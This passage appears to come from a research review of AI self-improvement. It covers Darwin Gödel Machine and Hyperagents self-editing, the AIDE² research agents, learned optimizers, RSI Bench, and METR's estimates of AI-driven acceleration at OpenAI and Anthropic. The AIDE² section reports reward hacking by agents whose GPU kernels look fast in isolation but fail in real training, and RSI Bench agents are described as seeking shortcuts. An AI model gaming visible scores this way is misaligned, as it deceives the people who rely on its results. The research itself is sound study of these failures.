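In October 2026 Rong He used the DGM's public logs to examine individual edits. The loop usually chooses at random which failed task to show to o1, so the parent's other failures can serve as a control group. If showing o1 a failure helps to repair it, the new agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed.

The edits did not repair the failure that prompted them more often than they repaired other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, while 16.4 would be expected if the choice of failure made no difference. The repair rate was 8.3% for the failure shown and 11.6% for the others, with a 95% interval for the difference of −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points. The test had roughly a 90% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 points, so a large effect is unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one.

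The feedback could still be useful. The DGM instructs o1 to propose something general, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, a tool for editing a range of lines. If such a tool helped equally with many tasks, its benefit would not show up in this test.

A rough check using the logs found that better agents did not make better edits in the main SWE-bench run. For every 10 points higher a parent scored, the average effect of its edit was 1.5 points lower, though the interval just includes zero. The analysis measured the parent's score on one half of the tasks and the effect of the edit on the other half, to avoid counting lucky scores as ability. However, a better agent has fewer easy improvements left, so its edits could have smaller effects even if it had become more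 skilled at making them. A fair comparison would have better and worse agents edit the same agent.

The previous section's simulation reproduced the DGM's rise by selecting among edits with an average effect of zero. Ninety percent of simulated main runs reached a best score between 37% and 65%, so two runs of the same system could easily differ by 11 points, the gap between the main run and the fixed-editor run. But the simulation's settings come from the logs it is meant to explain. It shows that the rise can be explained without better editing, but not whether the agents became better at editing.

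#### Evidence for self-editing

Self-editing had one clear advantage in that a larger share of edits produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, the share was 49% when agents edited themselves and 33% when the initial agent made all the edits. On Polyglot, the shares were 75% and 23%.

The initial agent seems to have become less able to modify its descendants' code as that code changed. Its success rate fell from 42% to 23% between the first and second halves of the SWE-bench run. Among self-editing agents, the rate rose from 43% to 55%, but with about 40 attempts in each half, the rise could be chance. The logs are therefore better evidence that self-editing prevents a decline in skill than that it improves skill. A loop with more working candidates still has more to select from, which may be why the DGM did better than its fixed-editor version. This advantage is limited, because if 43% of edits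 already work, raising the rate to 100% would only multiply the number of working candidates by 2.3.

He also ran controlled experiments, which show that feedback can direct an edit under some conditions. A small Qwen model revised its own instructions after seeing one question it had failed, along with the correct answer. With the revised instructions, it answered that question correctly 52% of the time and the other questions it had failed 27% of the time. But it also failed 31% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and its overall score fell by 19 points. Many revisions had removed or changed a line about the length and format of answers. When He added faulty rules to the instructions, so that many failures had a common cause, revisions raised the score by 5.4 points on average.

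A second study used held-out questions and did not let the model change the format instructions. Qwen was 20 percentage points more likely to repair a failure when it had seen that failure rather than a similar one. For a model from Microsoft's Phi family, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. Held-out scores rose mainly where many failures had the same repairable cause, such as an error in a helper function. Over eight rounds of revision, loops that started with a faulty rule gained 13 to 15 points, while those that started with sound instructions gained almost nothing.

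A harness fault that affects many tasks is therefore a good target for self-modification. As an agent removes such faults, its remaining failures may have less in common, so each edit would help less. These results come from small models, and the DGM logs come from a single system using models from 2024. A stronger model that sees the failure while it writes the code might target its edits much better.

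### Making the editing routine editable

The DGM's agents can rewrite their own tools, but not the procedure that turns a failed task into a proposed change. Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent gets little more than the locations of the code and past results, and an instruction to change any part of the code.

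On coding, where the DGM's hand-written procedure already works well, the new freedom brought no measurable benefit. The hyperagents' score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the DGM's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Differences appeared in other fields, where one task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper and another was to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. Over five runs, the hyperagents' median test scores were 71% accuracy on papers and 0.37 on robots, compared with 0% and 0.21 when the first meta agent made all the edits. A version of the DGM that the researchers had customized by hand for these tasks reached 59% and 0.35, which was not a statistically significant difference from the hyperagents.

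Zhang and colleagues then measured editing skill separately. They took meta agents that had evolved on papers and robots, froze them, and gave each one 50 rounds to improve a task agent in a new field, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Their measure, improvement@50, is the gain in test accuracy from the starting task agent to the best one produced. By transferring the two parts of a hyperagent separately, they could also see which of them mattered:

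| Transferred from earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that a loop can produce a better editor. The evolved meta agent and the original one started from the same task agent, had the same number of rounds, and worked in a field that was new to both. Agents from the customized DGM showed no such gain. The evolved meta agents had built themselves a record of scores across versions and a memory for storing conclusions. In one note, an agent recorded that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept almost everything, and planned a correction.

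It remains uncertain how general this skill is. The starting task agent scored zero simply because its answers were not in the required format. The same problem had occurred with paper reviews, so a meta agent that had learned to fix formats there could make a large gain in the new field without knowing much else about improving agents. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues started from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader designed by people. The loop raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, a useful gain but much smaller than 62 points.

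The advantage also faded with time. After 200 rounds of self-editing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those starting from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience made early progress much faster, but there is little sign that it improved the final result. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

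### AIDE² and research agents

The most extensive recent experiment is on agents that do machine learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Weco AI's AIDE², which has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness. Because the budget is fixed, a rewritten agent cannot get a better grade just by spending more.

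The research agent gets a public score for each attempt as it works, then submits one solution. The outer loop grades that solution on private data, and the agent never sees the grade. A rewrite passes the gate and replaces the incumbent only if its average private grade is higher. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed had beaten the incumbent on the public score.

In an eight-day run, the outer agent made 99 proposals and the gate accepted seven, raising the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four proposals. These counts alone are weak evidence of improvement, because a gate that compared 99 equally good proposals using noisy scores would accept about four by luck. Part of the higher grade may also come from the final agent's patch to one task's scoring script,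 which had failed every test case if a single case failed. The patch was sensible but did not make the agent better at research.

The held-out tests are much stronger evidence. They cover programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench), research codebases (FML-Bench) and a weather model (WeatherBench 2), none of which influenced the selection:

| Measure | Initial agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Weco's own agent |
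|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, mean percentile | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench, mean improvement | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Reward hacking (lower is better) | 55% | 39% | 32% | 39% |

The final agent improved on the initial one in all four fields, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. It was clearly better than Weco's agent on ALE-Bench and probably better on WeatherBench 2, where each agent had only three runs. On FML-Bench the two were about equal. Most of the improvement came by step 47, and the next 38 steps clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

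The improvements also carried over to stronger models. On ALE-Bench, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final harness, while Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the initial one. On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

One of the main changes was to divide the agent's effort among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, instead of always working on the best solution so far. Another was to replace the full history in every prompt with a short summary, which made prompts up to about 50 times smaller and left more of the budget for attempts. Other additions did nothing. One rule was supposed to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs, it had never changed a choice. A gate that tests whole rewrites can accept useless code along with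 useful changes.

#### Less reward hacking

The last row of the table covers reward hacking, which the loop did not select for. Agents wrote GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, and saw how fast each one ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into real training code. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel seemed faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup.

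The rate fell from 21 of 38 cases (55%) to 12 (32%). Chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large, but the final agent's lead over Weco's is only three cases. Selection on private data may have favoured agents that don't rely on tricks specific to the visible score, and the final agent's prompts include a reminder that a hidden test will decide the result. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites were responsible.

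#### The ignition test

The research agents improved in the main run, but this does not show that they became better at self-improvement, because Weco's own agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop, where the rewriting happens, and compared it with Weco's agent in the same role. Both began by rewriting the step-47 agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

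The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with Weco's. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and Weco's after about 40, which might mean that the evolved agent learns faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because there were only three runs with each agent. Both averages were close to the 0.778 that the main run reached, so the selection tasks may have left little room for a difference to show.

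The result's significance also depends on the strength of Weco's agent, which took two years to engineer and scored well above the initial research agent on the selection tasks. If the initial agent would have run the outer loop badly, matching Weco's agent would be a large improvement in the ability to improve agents. Nobody has tested the initial agent in that role, so we don't know whether it would have. Srikanth and colleagues judged that more runs of their own comparison would be too expensive. Comparing the evolved agent with the initial one might need fewer runs, because the difference between them is probably larger.

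## Whether search can find better learning algorithms

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar agents rewrite their harness but not the language model inside it. A self-improvement loop could also change how models learn. A better learning algorithm might be worth more than a better editing tool, because every model trained with it would benefit, including the models that help find the next algorithm. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and worked on it decades before coding agents existed.

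### Two nested loops

Meta-learning puts one loop inside another. The inner loop trains a model by adjusting its weights step by step to reduce a loss. The outer loop tries to improve the update rule that makes those adjustments. It evaluates a candidate rule by training a model with it and scoring the result, then changes the rule and tries again.

In ordinary gradient descent, the inner loop follows a formula that a person chose: each step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights $\theta$. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the formula with a neural network $g$:

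$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$$

The network receives the gradient and outputs the change to the weights. It has weights of its own, $\phi$, which the outer loop adjusts to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \operatorname{average}_{f}\big[\,w_1 f(\theta_1) + w_2 f(\theta_2) + \dots + w_T f(\theta_T)\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is a training problem drawn at random, $T$ is the length of the inner run, and $w_t$ is the weight on the loss at step $t$. An update rule found this way is called a learned optimizer.

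The learned optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues was a small recurrent network that updated each weight separately, so it could train models of different sizes. It learned by training a one-layer network to recognize handwritten digits in runs of 100 steps. On that task it beat Adam and other hand-designed rules with tuned learning rates, and it kept its lead when a run continued to 200 steps. It also worked on a network with twice as many units and on one with two layers. But it failed when the researchers switched the network's activation function to ReLU, a change most practitioners would consider small.

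The "no free lunch" theorems, which Andrychowicz and colleagues cite, show that no method of combinatorial optimization beats random search on average over all possible problems. A learned optimizer can therefore be better only on some kinds of problem, and its value depends on how closely the problems it was trained on resemble the ones it is used for.

The outer loop in this experiment trained the learned rule with Adam, a hand-designed rule whose learning rate was chosen by random search. The experiment did not use the learned rule to train a successor.

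### Why long runs give a costly and noisy signal

A user mostly cares about the loss at the end of training. Scoring only the last step ($w_T = 1$ and the other weights zero) matches this, but gives the outer loop only one piece of information per run. Andrychowicz and colleagues weighted every step equally and passed the outer gradient back through 20 steps at a time. This takes much less computation, but it favours rules that make quick early progress over rules that reach a lower final loss.

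Long runs also make the score extremely sensitive to small changes in the rule. Suppose the loss is proportional to the squared distance from the best weights, and a rule multiplies that distance by 0.99 at every step. After 100 steps the loss is down to 13% of its starting value. A slightly different rule that multiplies the distance by 1.01 raises the loss about sevenfold. After 10,000 steps the first rule has brought the loss practically to zero, and the second has multiplied it by about $10^{86}$, so the score used by the outer loop changes very sharply between two similar rules. Real networks are less regular, and small changes to the rule can send training along quite different paths.

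Averaging over nearby rules smooths the cliff. One method, evolution strategies, adds a small random change $\sigma\epsilon$ to the rule's weights, subtracts the same change, and compares the two scores:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\phi) \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(\phi + \sigma\epsilon) - \mathcal{L}(\phi - \sigma\epsilon)}{2\sigma}\,\epsilon$$

Each comparison takes two training runs and gives only a rough estimate of which way to move, so the outer loop has to average many comparisons.

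The choice of objective for the outer loop matters as much as how precisely the loop measures it. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimizer rewarded for low training loss reduced that loss faster than existing methods, but the models it trained did poorly on test data. An optimizer rewarded for low validation loss produced models that generalized better.

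### VeLO

The largest attempt to overcome these problems with computing power came from Google. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a learned optimizer, *VeLO*, on a wide range of generated tasks, including image classifiers, language models and even other learned optimizers. Training used between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Each outer update averaged results from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks, and the inner runs went to completion.

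VeLO consists of two networks. A tiny one with four hidden units per layer computes the change to each weight of the model being trained. A larger one sets the tiny network's weights, using information about each block of the model's weights as a whole, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. This design keeps the computation per step low while allowing the update rule to change over a run. Because the outer loop scored VeLO only on the final loss, the training loss sometimes levels off or even rises for a while before falling further.

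On 83 test tasks, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. It was more than four times as fast on about half the tasks and more than sixteen times as fast on 14%. Without any tuning, VeLO also usually beat a stronger hand-designed rule that had been given 1,000 tuning trials per task.

These tasks were small enough to finish within an hour on one chip, and they resembled the ones VeLO was trained on. An independent evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), instead used the MLCommons benchmark of more realistic training problems. It found that VeLO was not faster than its competitors at reducing training loss, and that the models it trained were not reliably better. VeLO also needed some tuning after all, because the user must specify the number of training steps in advance, and the results depend on that number.

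The computation needed to produce the outer signal probably explains much of this gap. A designer who needs tens of thousands of training runs per update has to keep each run short, and a rule selected on short runs of small models may be wrong for large ones. More computing power reduces the noise in the outer loop's score, but the bias from selecting rules on small tasks remains.

By 2026, training a learned optimizer took far less compute. Abhinav Moudgil, Boris Knyazev and Eugene Belilovsky reported that year that they had trained theirs, Celo2, in only 4.5 GPU-hours. It still trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters stably, while VeLO, they said, had failed to generalize beyond about 600 million. They simplified the learned update rule, normalized its updates and combined it with techniques from recent hand-designed optimizers. So the main advance since VeLO came from people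 redesigning the search, rather than from a learned optimizer improving its successor.

### Learned optimizers that train learned optimizers

A learned optimizer is a neural network, so in principle it can be trained by another learned optimizer. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reports a final test in which a learned optimizer trained new ones from scratch. The paper compares this to a self-hosting compiler, which can compile its own source code. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't suggest that improvements would compound, because when a correct compiler compiles itself twice, the second copy is normally identical to the first. Reproducing itself is a demanding test of a system's generality, but the system can pass without producing a better copy.

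Metz (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, describes an experiment that comes closer to recursive self-improvement. It started with a population of optimizers whose weights were random, and used no hand-designed optimizer anywhere. There were three layers:

1. Learned optimizers trained ordinary models.
2. Learned optimizers also updated the weights of the learned optimizers, to make them better at training those models.
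3. Population-based training, a method that copies and varies the more successful members of a group, chose which optimizers did the updating.

Progress was slow at first because random rules produce almost no learning. As the optimizers improved, they became better at improving themselves, and progress sped up rapidly. Of the experiments on learned optimizers discussed here, this one gives the clearest evidence of gains that grew from round to round.

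It is less clear how much follows from it, because a process that starts from nearly nothing can accelerate for a while even if it has a hard ceiling. Let $q$ be the quality of the optimizer and $Q$ the best quality that its design allows. If progress depends on both the optimizer's quality and the room left for improvement, then

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = kq\left(1 - \frac{q}{Q}\right)$$

Progress speeds up until $q$ reaches half of $Q$, then slows. An optimizer that begins at 1% of its ceiling will show feedback for most of its early history. Good's argument depends on the feedback continuing beyond what people can already design, and the early acceleration is not evidence that it will. The top layer also stayed fixed.

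Adding more levels does not seem to change this. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) used gradient descent to adjust the learning rate of gradient descent, then adjusted the settings of that process in the same way, and so on through further levels. As they added levels, the settings a person chose at the top mattered less. That makes the method easier to use, but also suggests that each extra level has less influence than the one below.

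### Searching for rules that people can read

Search can also look for learning algorithms written as short programs. AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and three colleagues at Google described in 2020, began with empty programs and basic mathematical operations. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from examples. An evolutionary search added, removed and changed instructions, and kept the programs that did well on small image classification tasks.

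The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, then found refinements that researchers also use, such as normalizing the gradient and averaging weights over time. On held-out images, the best program was about 84% accurate, compared with 82% for a standard two-layer network. This is impressive for a search that started with nothing, but the methods it rediscovered were decades behind the state of the art, and the evolutionary search itself did not change.

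Lion, published by Xiangning Chen and colleagues in 2023, came from a search that started with AdamW, a variant of Adam in wide use. The searchers tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks and simplified the winner by hand. If $g_t$ is the gradient and $m_t$ a running average of past gradients, Lion's standard form is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left[\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m_t + 0.1\,g_t) + \lambda w_t\right]$$

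$$m_{t+1} = 0.99\,m_t + 0.01\,g_t$$

The sign function keeps only the direction, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from the slight shrinkage caused by the term $\lambda w_t$. Lion stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two, which saves memory. Chen and his co-authors reported that Lion cut the computing needed to pretrain some image models by up to a factor of five, and that it was about as good as Adam or somewhat better on language models.

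After several independent searches, the researchers began another from the best program found so far. This let them build on a good result, but they did not use Lion to search for its successor, so the new search was no better at finding improvements than the earlier ones.

In later comparisons, new optimizers generally showed a smaller advantage. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned ten optimizers with equal care for training language models. The fastest, such as Muon and SOAP, were designed by humans, and even their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Gains measured on small models may therefore overstate a new rule's benefit on large ones, whether the rule was designed by people or found by search.

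### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

The most successful discovered rule so far is for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Human-designed rules usually have the agent predict its future reward and then favour actions that turn out better than predicted. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the search determine more of the rule. Their agents made additional predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network used the agent's actions and what followed to produce targets for both the agent's predictions and its behaviour. The outer loop adjusted this network so that the agents it trained earned more reward.

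The search ran on 57 Atari games and produced a rule called Disco57. This rule outperformed the leading human-designed methods on those games and on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search. Finding it took about 600 million steps of play per game, which the researchers equate to three ordinary experiments. A rule discovered in 103 environments did even better in unfamiliar ones.

This is good evidence that search can beat human designers at a central part of machine learning. However, the improvement from 57 to 103 environments came from more varied data rather than a better search method, since the outer loop used conventional, human-designed methods in both cases. A true second round would use Disco57 to help discover the next rule and compare the result with that of an equally long search using the old methods.

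### Agents that do research on training

Language model agents offer another way to run the outer loop. Instead of making blind changes to a formula, an agent can read about past attempts, choose an experiment, write the code and interpret the result. It can change the data, the architecture or the training schedule as well as the update rule. (AlphaEvolve's faster training code for Gemini was a narrower example, since it left the learning algorithm alone.)

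The company Scale AI published a test of this ability in December 2026. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports that about 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, and that Schmidhuber was among the advisers. An agent gets code, data, a working baseline and a validation script it can run without limit. It has a fixed budget of up to 12 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. A clean environment then scores its submission on a hidden test.

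If the baseline scores $b$, the submission $s$, and the best score theoretically possible is $s^*$, the agent's result is

$$100 \times \frac{s-b}{s^*-b}$$

On one task, for example, raising the share of problems solved from the baseline's 11% to 74% earns a score of 71. A submission that is worse than the baseline gets a negative score, and an invalid one gets zero.

Yi and Gosai tested 13 leading models, with three attempts at each task. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged above 6.2% on the tasks about pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The models did better on infrastructure and later stages of training. They often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

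The low score for pretraining can mislead because it is measured against a theoretical best that is not always achievable. For some tasks that best is a loss of zero, which no language model can reach because text is never fully predictable. Suppose a pretraining task has a baseline loss of 3.28, the target in a well-known public race to train a small language model quickly. Closing 6.2% of the gap to zero would lower the loss to 3.08. In the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, loss falls roughly as computing power to the power −0.05, so that improvement would normally take about 3.6 times as much computing. On a task scored this way, 6% would be a large achievement. The score still shows that agents find it hard to beat a good baseline, but "94% of the gap remains" would be a poor description of how far they have to go.

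The benchmark also isn't recursive. An agent improves a training recipe and the grader scores it, but nobody uses the recipe to train a new agent that tries the tasks again. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7%, against 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier. But both are products of a company with a large human staff, so people may have produced the gain. The gain is also uncertain. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the standard error of an average over 45 tasks is about 4.5 points, although using the same tasks for both models cancels some of this error.

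Small experiments have other limits as evidence about leading models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined which contributions to the public training race came from people and which came from agents. It cautions that a model with 124 million parameters may respond to different changes than one a thousand times larger. An agent may also already know a successful idea from published work, and the record leaves out failed ideas.

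### Faster-falling loss at OpenAI

AI companies run the same kind of loop at full scale, with people and AI agents working together. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

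The loss here is log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, on average. If the logarithms are natural, a fall of 0.156 in a year lowers perplexity by about 14%, compared with about 2% previously.

The loss record doesn't identify who or what produced each improvement. A sevenfold change is what one would expect if AI had started to improve its own training, but there is a simpler explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of human research at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model released around the time of the break as the product of two years of research. The flat stretch before the break, which would make any later progress look fast by comparison, also fits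 this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart.

RSI Bench gives this explanation some indirect support. The agents available before February 2026 were weaker than those that scored 6% or less on pretraining at the end of that year, so they are unlikely to have produced such a large break on their own. They may have helped people run experiments faster.

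A sevenfold change in loss is not a sevenfold change in ability either. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) emphasizes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to reason and act. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

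### AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

METR studied the cause more directly at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, it examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

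AI's 80% share of the acceleration amounts to a smaller share of total progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the acceleration is 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. By this simple calculation, 40% of present progress depends on AI assistance. People also still direct the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data in which Claude leads the company's research only by mid-2027.

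Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

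*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, offers a rival explanation that relies only on public data. It notes that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that nobody credited coding agents for that. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling in late 2025 and no earlier one. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. This explanation fits the timing well, but it does not account for the redacted evidence of AI's role in the current pace, which METR's researchers saw and found persuasive.

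#### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this study, sets out the reasoning. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If algorithms accounted for a share $a$ of the old pace, and computing power keeps growing as before, then doubling the total requires algorithms to improve $x$ times as fast, where

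$$ax + (1-a) = 2, \qquad x = 1 + \frac{1}{a}$$

With $a$ between a half and two thirds, $x$ is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each, labour has to become $x^2$ times as productive, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

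Anthropic employees informally reported a figure of about 12, but earlier estimates were lower. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reports of about two and four times, and urged caution about both. Kwa (2026) worked from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.

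### What would count as compounding

Even if AI caused the whole doubling, the loop might not compound. AI assistance could raise the pace of progress once without raising it further. The loop compounds only if each improvement increases researchers' productivity by a larger factor than the work needed for the next improvement grows. Suppose one doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes researchers 40% more productive, while the next doubling takes 30% more work. The pace then rises by about 8% ($1.4/1.3$). If the next doubling takes 50% more work, the pace falls by about 7%, even though the AI has become more useful.

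The published trends look more like steps than a curve that keeps bending upward. Nostalgebraist describes each company's progress as roughly linear before and after its break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined the earlier shift to reasoning models and also found that two straight lines fit the data better than the alternatives, which included a hyperbolic curve. One of its four measures, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

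Steady progress at the new pace would still be consistent with some feedback. Cotra argues that if ideas are getting harder to find, AI assistance has to keep improving just to hold the pace constant. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, but the analysis behind that judgment is redacted.

To distinguish compounding from a one-time speedup, researchers would need to show that AI caused the pace to rise again. They could give comparable teams the same computing budget and either the newest model or its predecessor, then measure how much each team improves a training recipe. Repeating this over several model generations would show whether the advantage grows. AIDE²'s ignition test compared harnesses in a similar way and found no clear difference. Comparing gains is also noisier than comparing scores. If each score has an independent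 standard error of 1 point, a gain between two scores has an error of 1.4, and the difference between two successive gains has an error of 2.4. METR's estimate for Anthropic already ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, so a further 20% rise in pace would be very difficult to detect.

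## Whether statistical tests can replace proofs of improvement

A statistical test is a compromise between proving that a change helps and keeping whatever scores higher. It cannot prove that any single change helps, but it can limit how often a loop accepts changes that do not. The most common acceptance rule, the greedy gate, has no such limit. It accepts any candidate that outscores the current version. According to a formula in *Masked Erosion* (2026), it would replace the current version with an identical copy 45% of the time if a tenth of the comparisons ended in a tie.

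### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) keeps the rule that a system must justify each change before making it, but accepts statistical evidence as the justification. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a procedure with five steps, which they revised in 2026:

1. The loop generates candidates in any way it likes and screens them on development data.
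2. It chooses one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It sets aside part of a total error budget for this test, before seeing any results.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks, and accepts the candidate only if the test passes.
5. It records the result and the budget spent, even if the test failed or broke off, and continues from whichever version is now in use.

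The fresh tasks in step 4 remove the winner's curse, because luck during screening does not carry over to them.

The error budget $\delta$ is the chance the designer will tolerate of ever making a false acceptance. One way to divide it is to allow the $k$-th test an error rate of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, these shares add up to no more than the budget, however many tests follow. This arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Sengupta (2026) found in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that a natural-looking alternative would have used 1.69 times its budget.

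Let $H_k$ be the event that the $k$-th candidate is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that the gate accepts it. The main theorem of Wu and colleagues is then

$$P(\text{any false acceptance}) \;\le\; \sum_k P(H_k \text{ and } A_k) \;\le\; \sum_k \alpha_k \;\le\; \delta$$

The first step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The second holds because each test passes a useless candidate with probability at most $\alpha_k$, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The tests don't have to be independent, and the proposer can learn from past results. If the score and the source of tasks stay the same, a 5% budget gives at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement.

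A gate that rejects everything would also satisfy the theorem, so the gate's value depends on how many good changes it accepts. Wu and colleagues do not claim to have invented the statistics. In 2015 Philip Thomas and two colleagues proposed high-confidence policy improvement for reinforcement learning. Their system replaces its policy only if past data give a high enough lower bound on the new policy's reward. If no candidate qualifies, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the system keeps its old policy.

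### A bet against "no improvement"

A conventional test is valid only if the designer chooses the number of tasks in advance. Someone who checks the result after every task and stops as soon as it looks good will wrongly accept changes far more often than the stated error rate. An e-value avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets.

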